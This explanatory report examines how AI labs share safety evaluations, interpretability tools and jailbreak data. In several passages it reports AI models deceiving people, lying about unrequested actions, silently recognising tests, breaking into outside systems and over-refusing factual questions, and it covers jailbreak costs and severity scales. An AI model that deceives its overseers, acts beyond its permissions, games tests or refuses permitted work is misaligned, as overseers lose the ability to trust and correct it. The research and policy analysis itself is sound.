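Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, which is some evidence that it did not design the exercise to favour its own models. But neither company sought an exact ranking, and the results don't support one. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score the transcripts, which could have introduced bias. Most of its tests also had models use tools through plain text, a format that OpenAI advises against and that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI developed almost all of its scheming scenarios by finding where its own smaller models failed, so the scenarios could have missed weaknesses specific to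 Claude.

Testing Claude models exposed errors in OpenAI's grader that OpenAI would have struggled to find using only its own models. In one jailbreak test, a simulated landlord who disliked babies and disabled people asked how to stay professional and within the law when talking to applicants. Both Claude models replied with lawful ways to screen tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which opened with a refusal, and failed Opus 4, which went straight to the lawful advice. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the Claude models, and after reading many transcripts OpenAI concluded that they explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own. A test that a lab has used only on its own models may partly measure their style.

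The comparison also revealed choices that a lab might not notice by testing only its own models. On a second set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but Claude often declined to answer while o3 nearly always tried. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that his company's models should probably refuse more often and Anthropic's less often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025). Anthropic learned that Opus 4's written reasoning tended to avoid words associated with lying, even while the model was deceiving someone. o3 usually stated its plan outright, which makes it easier to monitor.

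The faults that Anthropic found in OpenAI's models generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI did value a few test scenarios that were new to it, such as those on whistleblowing, spirituality and bizarre behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had expected this benefit, because designing a scenario involves too many choices for one team to explore.

Either company could have run many of these tests without the other's help, since the models were commercially available. Consent allowed them to test with relaxed safeguards and less risk of a dispute. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products, and shortly after the exercise Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access for allegedly doing so. Zaremba said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety team to keep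 its access.

Both men hoped to make the exchange regular. The Information reported in September 2026 that the companies were close to another deal, but neither appears to have published a second two-way exercise by early December. One-sided testing has continued, with Anthropic testing models from six developers in 2026 for failures such as altering records or hiding a code change. Such testing requires no negotiation, but the lab gets no tests of its own models in return, and readers have more reason to suspect its choice of tests.

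### Shared tools and who maintains them

Software is the most successful shared infrastructure. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect in May 2024 as a free toolkit for building multi-step tests, running them on any model and logging the results. UK AISI reported that year that other safety institutes and frontier labs were among the early contributors. By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed to the main program, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, also built its testing platform on Inspect.

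A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Volunteers contribute many of them, and a nonprofit called Arcadia Impact brings the code up to standard and repairs it when users report problems. In *Inspect Evals*, an appeal on the funding site Manifund, the maintainers asked for $50,000 to cover a gap in their budget. That is very little compared with the $100 million pay packages that labs were offering top researchers in 2025. Nobody can sell a well-maintained test, so each user has a reason to let others pay for the maintenance. The duopoly model predicts this when spillovers are high and members have not agreed what each will pay.

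Anthropic's auditing tool Petri also began as one organisation's project. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios, bringing the total to 181, and invited outsiders to write more. Anthropic ran each scenario with two auditor models, one of its own and one from OpenAI. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then scored every transcript, producing 1,086 scores for each model tested. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well, while xAI's Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then lying about them.

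Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version of Petri as a collaboration between Meridian and UK AISI's red team. Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. The arrangement gives Petri a neutral host with the right expertise, but a small group of people now maintains both Petri and Inspect, two of the field's main tools.

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities best known for measuring the speed of AI chips. Staff from companies such as Google and Microsoft helped develop it. It tests how often a chatbot gives harmful answers in 12 categories, including violent crime and self-harm, and grades it from poor to excellent, mostly by comparison with reference models. The first full version had about 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official tests. By contrast, Petri's users can read every scenario before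 they run it, so a good Petri result is weaker evidence if the developer might have trained for the test.

### Where sharing spoils a test

Developers train models on internet text, which can accidentally include public test questions. They can also train for a test on purpose. Anthropic had Claude work without supervision to train other models to score better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Anthropic wanted to find ways to fix those failures, and a higher score may reflect a real improvement. But a model can also learn to avoid lying in the situations on the test and still lie elsewhere. If AI systems can do this training by themselves, any lab can optimise for a published test with little effort, so evaluators need questions that the developer has never seen.

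Models can also behave well because they recognise a test. Anthropic tried to make Petri harder to recognise by rewriting its scenarios and adding a filter that made the auditor redo implausible messages. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47.3 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for the filter alone and 21.7 percent for the rewriting alone. However, some models then missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and amid mundane material. A model can therefore look safer on a more realistic test just because it overlooked that opportunity.

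A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Claude Opus 4.6 remarked on tests less often than its predecessor. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's warning that this improvement was hard to interpret because the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

The most realistic tests may require material that labs will not pool. Dish, an add-on to Petri, can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. UK AISI extended Petri to imitate a coding assistant inside an AI company, and models then suspected they were being tested much less often. A lab could make the imitation more realistic by using its own internal code and messages, but it is unlikely to send those to a rival. Labs are more likely to share the test's framework and each add their own confidential material.

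Another drawback of sharing evaluations is that every lab misses the same problems. Suppose three labs each have their own sabotage test, and each test misses one dangerous model in five. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss a given dangerous model 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. If the labs switch to one shared test of the same quality, all three will miss 20 percent of dangerous models.

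In practice, tests are never fully independent, partly because labs hire the same specialists. Apollo Research designed the scheming scenarios in the 2025 exercise with OpenAI, and Google DeepMind (2025) lists Apollo among the outside experts who help test its models, including Gemini 3. Both companies therefore get Apollo's expertise, along with any mistakes in its approach.

Evaluators can share test scenarios without sharing testing software. In a joint study described by the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026), the safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents leak private data during 12 ordinary tasks, such as customer support. They used the same scenarios, but each wrote its own testing software. If two such teams get different results, they have reason to suspect the software or the grading. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world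 AI misalignments?*, suggest using public records of real chatbot conversations to complement prompts written by researchers, which can be narrow or easy to recognise.

Labs' scores also serve as marketing. VentureBeat presented the 2025 exercise as help for businesses choosing a model and advised them to compare vendors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which gives companies letter grades, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because its set of evaluations was broader. A lab that earns credit for the breadth of its own test suite has a small reason to keep that suite distinctive. Bad scores are also easy to publicise. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for causes such as radicalisation. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini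 3 Pro nearly always did. The paper's subtitle is "GPT and Claude Improved, Gemini Worsened". If labs chose a joint test by consensus, each would have an incentive to oppose questions on which its model looked bad.

### Hidden questions

An outside body that keeps some questions secret can prevent contamination and make it harder to train for a test. But to use the questions, it normally has to send them to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. The developer won't hand over the model instead. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so companies strictly control access to the weights.

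In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot that protected both sides. The testers were the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched to promote outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI used unreleased AILuminate prompts, and the Singapore institute wrote its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

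MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the procedure. The parties first approved the code that would run the test. The hardware then produced a cryptographic proof that it was running only that code. The encrypted prompts and the model's weights entered a secure enclave, a sealed part of Google's computers, only after this proof. In AVERI's own run, only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Free software called PySyft managed the submissions and approvals, according to its developer, OpenMined, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

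The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that had been on the market for about a year. It shows that the procedure works, but not that a lab would accept it for its best model. An enclave lets rivals test each other's models without revealing their questions, which the 2025 exercise did not allow. It does not stop a model from recognising a test or improve a badly chosen question.

### Models that stay inside the lab

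The 2025 exercise and the 2026 pilot both used models that anyone could already buy, but the riskiest models may be ones that nobody outside the lab can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these have been hard to control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An earlier Axios article, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026), described both companies releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases.

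An unreleased model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into parts of Hugging Face during testing. Rivals therefore have a strong interest in how well unreleased models behave, but a lab has more to lose by letting rivals test an unreleased model than a released one. The test would show a competitor what the lab can do and perhaps what it plans to sell.

Governments have had more access than rival labs. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024, according to NIST, the American institute's parent agency. Because that arrangement was tied to a release, it would not prompt tests of a model that a lab never plans to release. A lab can also ask an outsider to check its own analysis. METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues,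 2025), which assesses the risks of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic has also published examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use, though the company chooses what to disclose.

Rivals could still contribute tests. A lab could run a competitor's sabotage test on its internal model and report only whether the result crossed an agreed threshold. Nobody else would see the model or its exact score. The others would have to trust the lab to run the test properly, unless an enclave like the one in Google's pilot proved which code had run. The tests would be most useful if labs ran them when they first used a model internally instead of waiting for its release.

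### A verdict on each part

| Part of the evaluation | Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the behaviour | Pool openly | Outsiders help write it, so no lab can shape it around a model that it knows will pass |
| Test items | Publish some for practice and leave the rest with a third party | The third party replaces them regularly, and labs also keep tests of their own |
| Software | Pool openly | Users commit money for maintenance, and evaluators keep at least one independent alternative |
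| Elicitation | Keep mostly private | The lab under test configures its own model or briefs the tester in confidence |
| Scores | Share with the tested lab first, then publish | The lab can correct errors but cannot block publication |
| Safety threshold | Publish as a common minimum | Every lab remains free to be stricter |

Labs can test each other's models without sharing their elicitation methods if each lab configures its own model for the test. However, a lab could then choose settings that make its model look safe or incapable. To guard against this, a third party could repeat a sample of the runs with the settings that customers or the lab's own staff actually use, and tell the testing lab only whether the results agreed.

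## Interpretability tools and access to model internals

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by sending messages and reading the replies, but interpretability research usually requires looking inside the model, at its weights or at the numbers it computes as it runs. Sharing these with a rival may also reveal how a lab built its product. Labs have still released a lot of interpretability work, almost all of it for models that anyone can download.

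### From activations to named features

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. This list, the activation, records what the model has worked out so far, but people can't read it directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

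Here x is the activation, each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f, which is never negative, is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers call the patterns features, and a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of them. In the basic version, training looks for the dictionary that minimises

|x − (f₁d₁ + … + fₙdₙ)|² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the f's to zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less exact. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature. One feature in a Google DeepMind dictionary responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

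An attribution graph shows how features affect one another. Researchers draw one by replacing parts of the model with transcoders, dictionaries that imitate the calculation a layer performs. The strength of a link is roughly the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting it to the second. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph links "Dallas" to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin". Researchers can check this by suppressing "Texas" and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) cautions that the graphs only partly reveal a model's steps.

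Two interpretability methods that Anthropic published in 2026 give their results in ordinary words. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model. One describes an activation in text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The Jacobian lens finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. In an example from *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens lists "spider" partway through Claude's processing, and when researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answers 6 instead of 8.

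Labs could share the theory behind an interpretability method, the code that runs it, trained dictionaries, findings about a particular model, or access to the model itself. The commercial stakes rise roughly in that order.

### What the labs have released

Anthropic released its code for attribution graphs in May 2025. Participants in its Fellows programme, which funds outside researchers, led the work with the group Decode Research. The code runs on popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That August, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the start-up Goodfire, the nonprofit EleutherAI and Decode published a joint review of the method and where it might go next. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced the review. By then, rivals were sharing what they knew about a method, though not about their own best models.

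Google released the largest set of dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that they cover every layer of every model in the open Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Making them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Few universities could pay for that, and it would be wasteful for several labs to repeat the work for the same model. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on why models make things up, how to find secrets hidden in a model, and how to train safer models.

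Alibaba followed with dictionaries for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares the public dictionaries, lists the text used to train Alibaba's dictionaries and both Gemma Scope releases as proprietary. A lab can therefore share a dictionary without releasing the text used to train it, though outsiders then can't reproduce the dictionary exactly.

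Much of this work ends up on Neuronpedia, a website created by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin. It lets people search more than 50 million features and other patterns, and change a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening them. It hosts releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and many independent researchers, and comes close to being a neutral host, although Anthropic is among its funders. OpenAI's recent contribution is modest. It is a small model that writes only Python code, built with few internal connections so that people could follow them. The site has no closed frontier models.

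Anthropic has gained improvements to its interpretability tools by publishing them. After it released the Jacobian lens in July 2026, someone posted a version on the forum LessWrong that is more faithful for a model's early layers. By October the Fellows programme had combined that idea with its own changes, which mainly discard noisy data. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the combined version reveals a model's intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier one, and they released it too. Outside researchers have also improved circuit tracing. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe how OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, extended it to a part of the model that the original graphs left out. They also added support for transcoders trained by researchers at Meta.

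### From open models to closed ones

This sharing helps frontier labs only if what researchers learn from open models is also true of closed ones. The two are fairly close in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a public closed model first matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January at four months.

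These figures make the open tools look better than they are, because those tools mostly cover much smaller models. Gemma Scope 2 covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. Two models with the same score may also work differently inside. Raschka points out that the comparison leaves out the closed labs' private models.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) distinguishes a method that works across models from a mechanism that is the same in every model. Methods seem to carry over well. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) evaluated their method on three closed Claude models and released trained versions for open ones. The Jacobian lens also works on both closed and open models.

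There is less evidence on mechanisms. Anthropic asked an outside researcher to review its work on the lens, and the reviewer's team reproduced parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne. In Claude's middle layers, swapping out the intermediate step, "France", changed the answer far more often than swapping out "Paris". This suggests that Claude first identifies the country and then looks up its capital. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the Qwen prompts. That would fit a simpler process, in which the model adds a general idea of Frenchness to the idea of a capital. The method therefore worked on Qwen, but the finding about Claude's intermediate step was only partly reproduced.

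A draft by Lin and colleagues describes another replication, of an Anthropic paper on how models represent emotions, using six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Both replications start from a finding about Claude and look for it in open models. The test that would matter most to a pool of labs is checking a finding first made on an open model against a closed frontier one. Only the closed model's owner can run that test, and nobody appears to have published one.

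Some findings from open models can be expected not to carry over to closed ones. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary design choices determine how readable a network is. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons (the network's basic computing units) in the last layer made sense to researchers. After changes to the design alone, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent did. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, a closed model with an unpublished design could be easier or harder to read than any open one. The newest models may also do things that older ones can't. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a weaker open model may be a poor place to study this ability.

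Dictionaries don't carry over between models, because a feature is a pattern in one model's activations, so a lab that wants a dictionary for its own model has to train it. Even the chat version of a model benefits from a different dictionary than the version before chat training, and Google DeepMind adjusted its dictionaries accordingly.

Labs could cheaply run the missing test of whether findings from open models also hold in closed ones. They could agree on 20 such findings, and each lab could check them on its best model and report only which ones held. If 18 held at every lab, the labs could trust open models for much of their basic research. If only five did, outside researchers would have a stronger case for access to closed models.

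### How far interpretability is from the product

Many researchers regard interpretability as safe to share because it is far from anything that labs sell. Customers don't choose a chatbot for its maker's feature dictionary, and publishing methods helps a company attract researchers. The releases support this view, since Google probably wouldn't have paid to store 110 petabytes for the public's benefit if it had thought the results would help a rival's chatbot. But they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a lab gives up less by releasing a tool it has stopped trying to improve, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had already given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

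One argument against sharing is that internals reveal a model's design. A full set of dictionaries has one for every layer, and each must match the length of that layer's activations, so publishing a set for a closed model would reveal how many layers it has and how wide they are. Companies keep these facts private, and outsiders try to find them. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the width of two OpenAI models for under $20, using only outputs available to customers.

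Interpretability can also improve training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its method helped researchers find the training data responsible. Such a repair improves the product, and explaining it could show a rival what is in Anthropic's data. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) openly presents its dictionaries as tools for developing models as well as explaining them, for instance by comparing a model before and after a round of training.

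Some companies now sell interpretability products. Goodfire, for example, offers them for language models and for the life sciences. It also publishes research, including *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that single neurons are readable enough to study directly. A company can give a method away and still profit if customers need its staff and software to use it, which is Teece's point about complementary assets.

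Interpretability teams at the big labs have moved closer to their labs' products. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described how Google DeepMind's team had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring activations during training and use to catch bad behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

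So far both companies have published their methods and kept private what they learn by applying them to their own training process, which satisfies both views. Anthropic had already used natural language autoencoders to audit two of its models when it released the code. It did not release the versions it had trained for Claude, or the data that caused the language fault. A lab can keep little of a method's benefit to itself, because rivals can rebuild the method from a paper, but it can gain a good deal by applying the method to private data. This arrangement might not last if customers began to pay extra for models with internal monitoring. A longer delay between a lab's first use of a method and its publication would be an early sign of the change.

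Labs have published some unflattering findings about their own models. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, its method detected signs in 16 percent of cases that Claude recognised the test, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 percent in real conversations. Every lab that relies on such tests needs to know that a model can recognise them without saying so, and Anthropic can share these figures without revealing how it trains Claude.

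Other findings would also help attackers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studied open models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. Labs should stop relying on those methods, but anyone who has downloaded such a model now also knows that the knowledge may be recoverable.

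Shared dictionaries will lose some of their value if single neurons are as readable as recent work suggests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) studies Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. The paper also reports that neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained tools, with no extra training, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A researcher who can work directly with neurons doesn't need a petabyte-scale project first, but still needs the weights.

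### Access that exposes less

A lab can let outsiders study a closed model without giving them a copy. It could invite a visiting researcher to work on its own computers, under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish only what it has cleared. The visitor could follow up unexpected results, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. But a skilled visitor from a competitor would also overhear conversations, see internal tools and learn which projects had failed, and would take that knowledge back. A researcher from a university or a government institute would be a safer choice. The lab's right to clear results needs limits, or the lab could suppress the ones it dislikes.

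A secure room limits what a visitor can take away. American courts use such rooms in patent cases, where each side's experts may need to read the other's source code. A model order from the federal court in Northern California puts the code on an offline computer in a locked room and forbids copying it to other devices. It also bars people who have seen a rival's most sensitive technical information from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. AI labs could adapt that rule by barring visitors from working on competing models for a period, though researchers might be reluctant to accept it.

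People in such a room must also be able to confirm that the model they are examining is the one the lab actually uses. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury, England, examined the source code of equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone networks. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they examined matched the code in use. A lab could show its visitors an older or tamer model. The cryptographic proof in Google's 2026 testing pilot could help if it covered the weights as well as the code.

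A lab exposes the least when it runs outsiders' queries on its own model and returns only the results. Neuronpedia already offers such a service for two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers send text and receive descriptions of the model's activations. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the standard limit as 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens (words or parts of words). At 1,920 tokens an hour, a million-token record of an AI agent's work would take about 22 days. Researchers can ask for a higher limit, but the method takes a lot of computation wherever it runs, because it writes hundreds of tokens to explain each token it reads.

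Answers alone can also mislead. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, and Anthropic catches many of these errors by comparing the description with the original text, which an outsider who received only the description could not do. In Anthropic's own trial, it trained a model to have a hidden motive and set an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3 percent without them. An outside auditor would therefore need many queries and a second method to confirm the results, and each extra query could reveal more about the model's design.

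Labs could limit outside access to their models' internals much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the flights that rival countries made over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that countries could use only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own. Labs could similarly agree which layers an outsider may query, how many times, and whether each query returns a number, a word or a paragraph. The host lab would supply the computers, and a neutral third party could check the software and keep a log.

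### A verdict on each layer

| Layer | Can a lab keep the benefit? | Who else gains? | What does sharing reveal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Hardly at all | Every lab with staff who can apply it | Almost nothing | Publish |
| Code | Very little, since rivals can rebuild it from the paper | Rivals and outside researchers, who also improve it | Little, once the lab removes links to its internal systems | Pool openly and share the cost of upkeep |
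| Dictionaries for open models | Very little | Anyone who studies those models | Nothing about closed models | Fund jointly, but only while they outperform cheaper methods |
| Dictionaries for closed models | Some, as a tool for improving the model | Mainly rivals, who learn about the design | The number and width of layers | Keep private |
| Findings about a closed model | A good deal if they explain how to train a better one | All labs, and attackers in some cases | Faults, and sometimes training data | Share faults that other labs may have, and keep the details of the training data private |
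| Weights and activations | Most of it | A rival could run a copy of the model | Nearly everything | Never pool the weights, but answer agreed queries through a neutral host and admit visitors from outside the industry |

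## Red-teaming data and incident reports

Labs can publish most interpretability methods without helping anyone do harm, but records of their models' failures are harder to share. An attack that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models, so an early warning could help every lab protect its models, while a leak could show attackers how to exploit them.

### What each record gives away

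An attack prompt is the exact text that made a model misbehave, and anyone who obtains it can try it the same day. Other labs can use a description of the class of weakness, such as a filter missing requests in a certain format, to decide where to look, but an attacker would still have to work out how to exploit it. A severity rating reveals only that a flaw exists and how much damage it could do.

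Labs also build datasets to train their safeguards. Many labs use classifiers, which are separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. Classifiers learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The labels show what a lab considers harmful, and some examples contain the dangerous information that the lab wants to block.

A misuse report describes someone's attempt to use a model for fraud, hacking or another crime, so it may include customers' personal data. An incident report describes a model that acted outside its instructions. It can expose the most, because explaining what went wrong may require the lab to describe an unreleased model, its training and the weak points of the lab's network.

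### The Forum's agreement

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement to exchange such information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it had already tried a simpler approach, alerting researchers at its other member companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

Taking part is voluntary and open only to members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members can share three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safeguards or security, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, including evidence about who is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting autonomously. Other members receive the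 information in confidence, under legal and technical rules that the Forum set up to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

Recipients can use what they receive for nine purposes, which Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists. They can use it to:

- detect threats
- develop models more safely
- prepare for incidents
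- evaluate models
- improve safeguards
- do safety research
- write internal safety policies
- monitor for misuse
- fix flaws in their own systems

A lab could therefore generate training examples to close a known safety gap, but it could not use a rival's report to make its model better at coding, because the list does not include that use.

That limit is easier to apply to a jailbreak than to a capability of concern. A lab that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do will find it hard to ignore that when planning its own products. The Forum has not published the full agreement, and a forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that outsiders can't tell how or whether the members will enforce it.

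The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The exchange had also helped the Forum write guidance and build test data for prompts in biology and cybersecurity that could serve good or bad ends. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gave no example. Members evidently use the channel, but outsiders can't tell how often, because the Forum has published no count of reports sent or flaws fixed.

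Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also calls for companies to routinely share jailbreak data with each other. The Forum could safely release the number of reports per quarter and the typical time between finding a flaw and warning others.

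The channel also does not reach some labs that need it. FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but that those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, does not belong to the Forum. Gemini's maker, Google, does, so membership does not guarantee strong safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

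### A common severity scale

A lab that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a scale for rating jailbreaks that get AI models to help with cyberattacks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likened it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The rating combines scores for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*).

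Anthropic had published a draft scale with almost the same four parts a few months earlier. It defined capability gain as how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and breadth as how many offensive tasks the jailbreak works on. The other two scores measure how easily an attacker could find the jailbreak and how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but not lower it.

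A jailbreak's severity rating can fall even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software. When Log4Shell became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe because no other tool could find the vulnerability. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores 0. A lab that receives a rating therefore needs to know when the sender made it and which other tools the sender compared the model with.

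The Forum has not yet tested whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December. CVSS ratings have been inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues report that 68 percent of 59 CVSS users gave a different severity when asked to rate the same software flaws a second time. Labs also have a reason to rate their own flaws low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want independent experts to hear appeals and labs to publish how often they overrule those experts.

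### Why a lab might stay silent

Suppose two labs each find five weaknesses a year that also affect the other's model. A warning saves the recipient $4 million if it arrives at once, and the saving halves with each week of delay. Sending a warning costs $1 million in staff time, legal review and embarrassment. If both labs send every warning immediately, each saves $20 million and spends $5 million. But a lab that sends nothing while its rival keeps sending saves the same $20 million and spends nothing. And if lawyers take two weeks to clear each warning, it saves only the $1 million it costs to send, so neither lab gains from the exchange even if both send every warning.

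Sharing can also lose money for the better lab when two labs differ widely in ability. If one finds ten weaknesses a year that are common to both and the other finds one, the better lab spends $10 million to save $4 million. It may still share because a serious accident at its rival would hurt it too, but it can't count on getting equally good warnings back.

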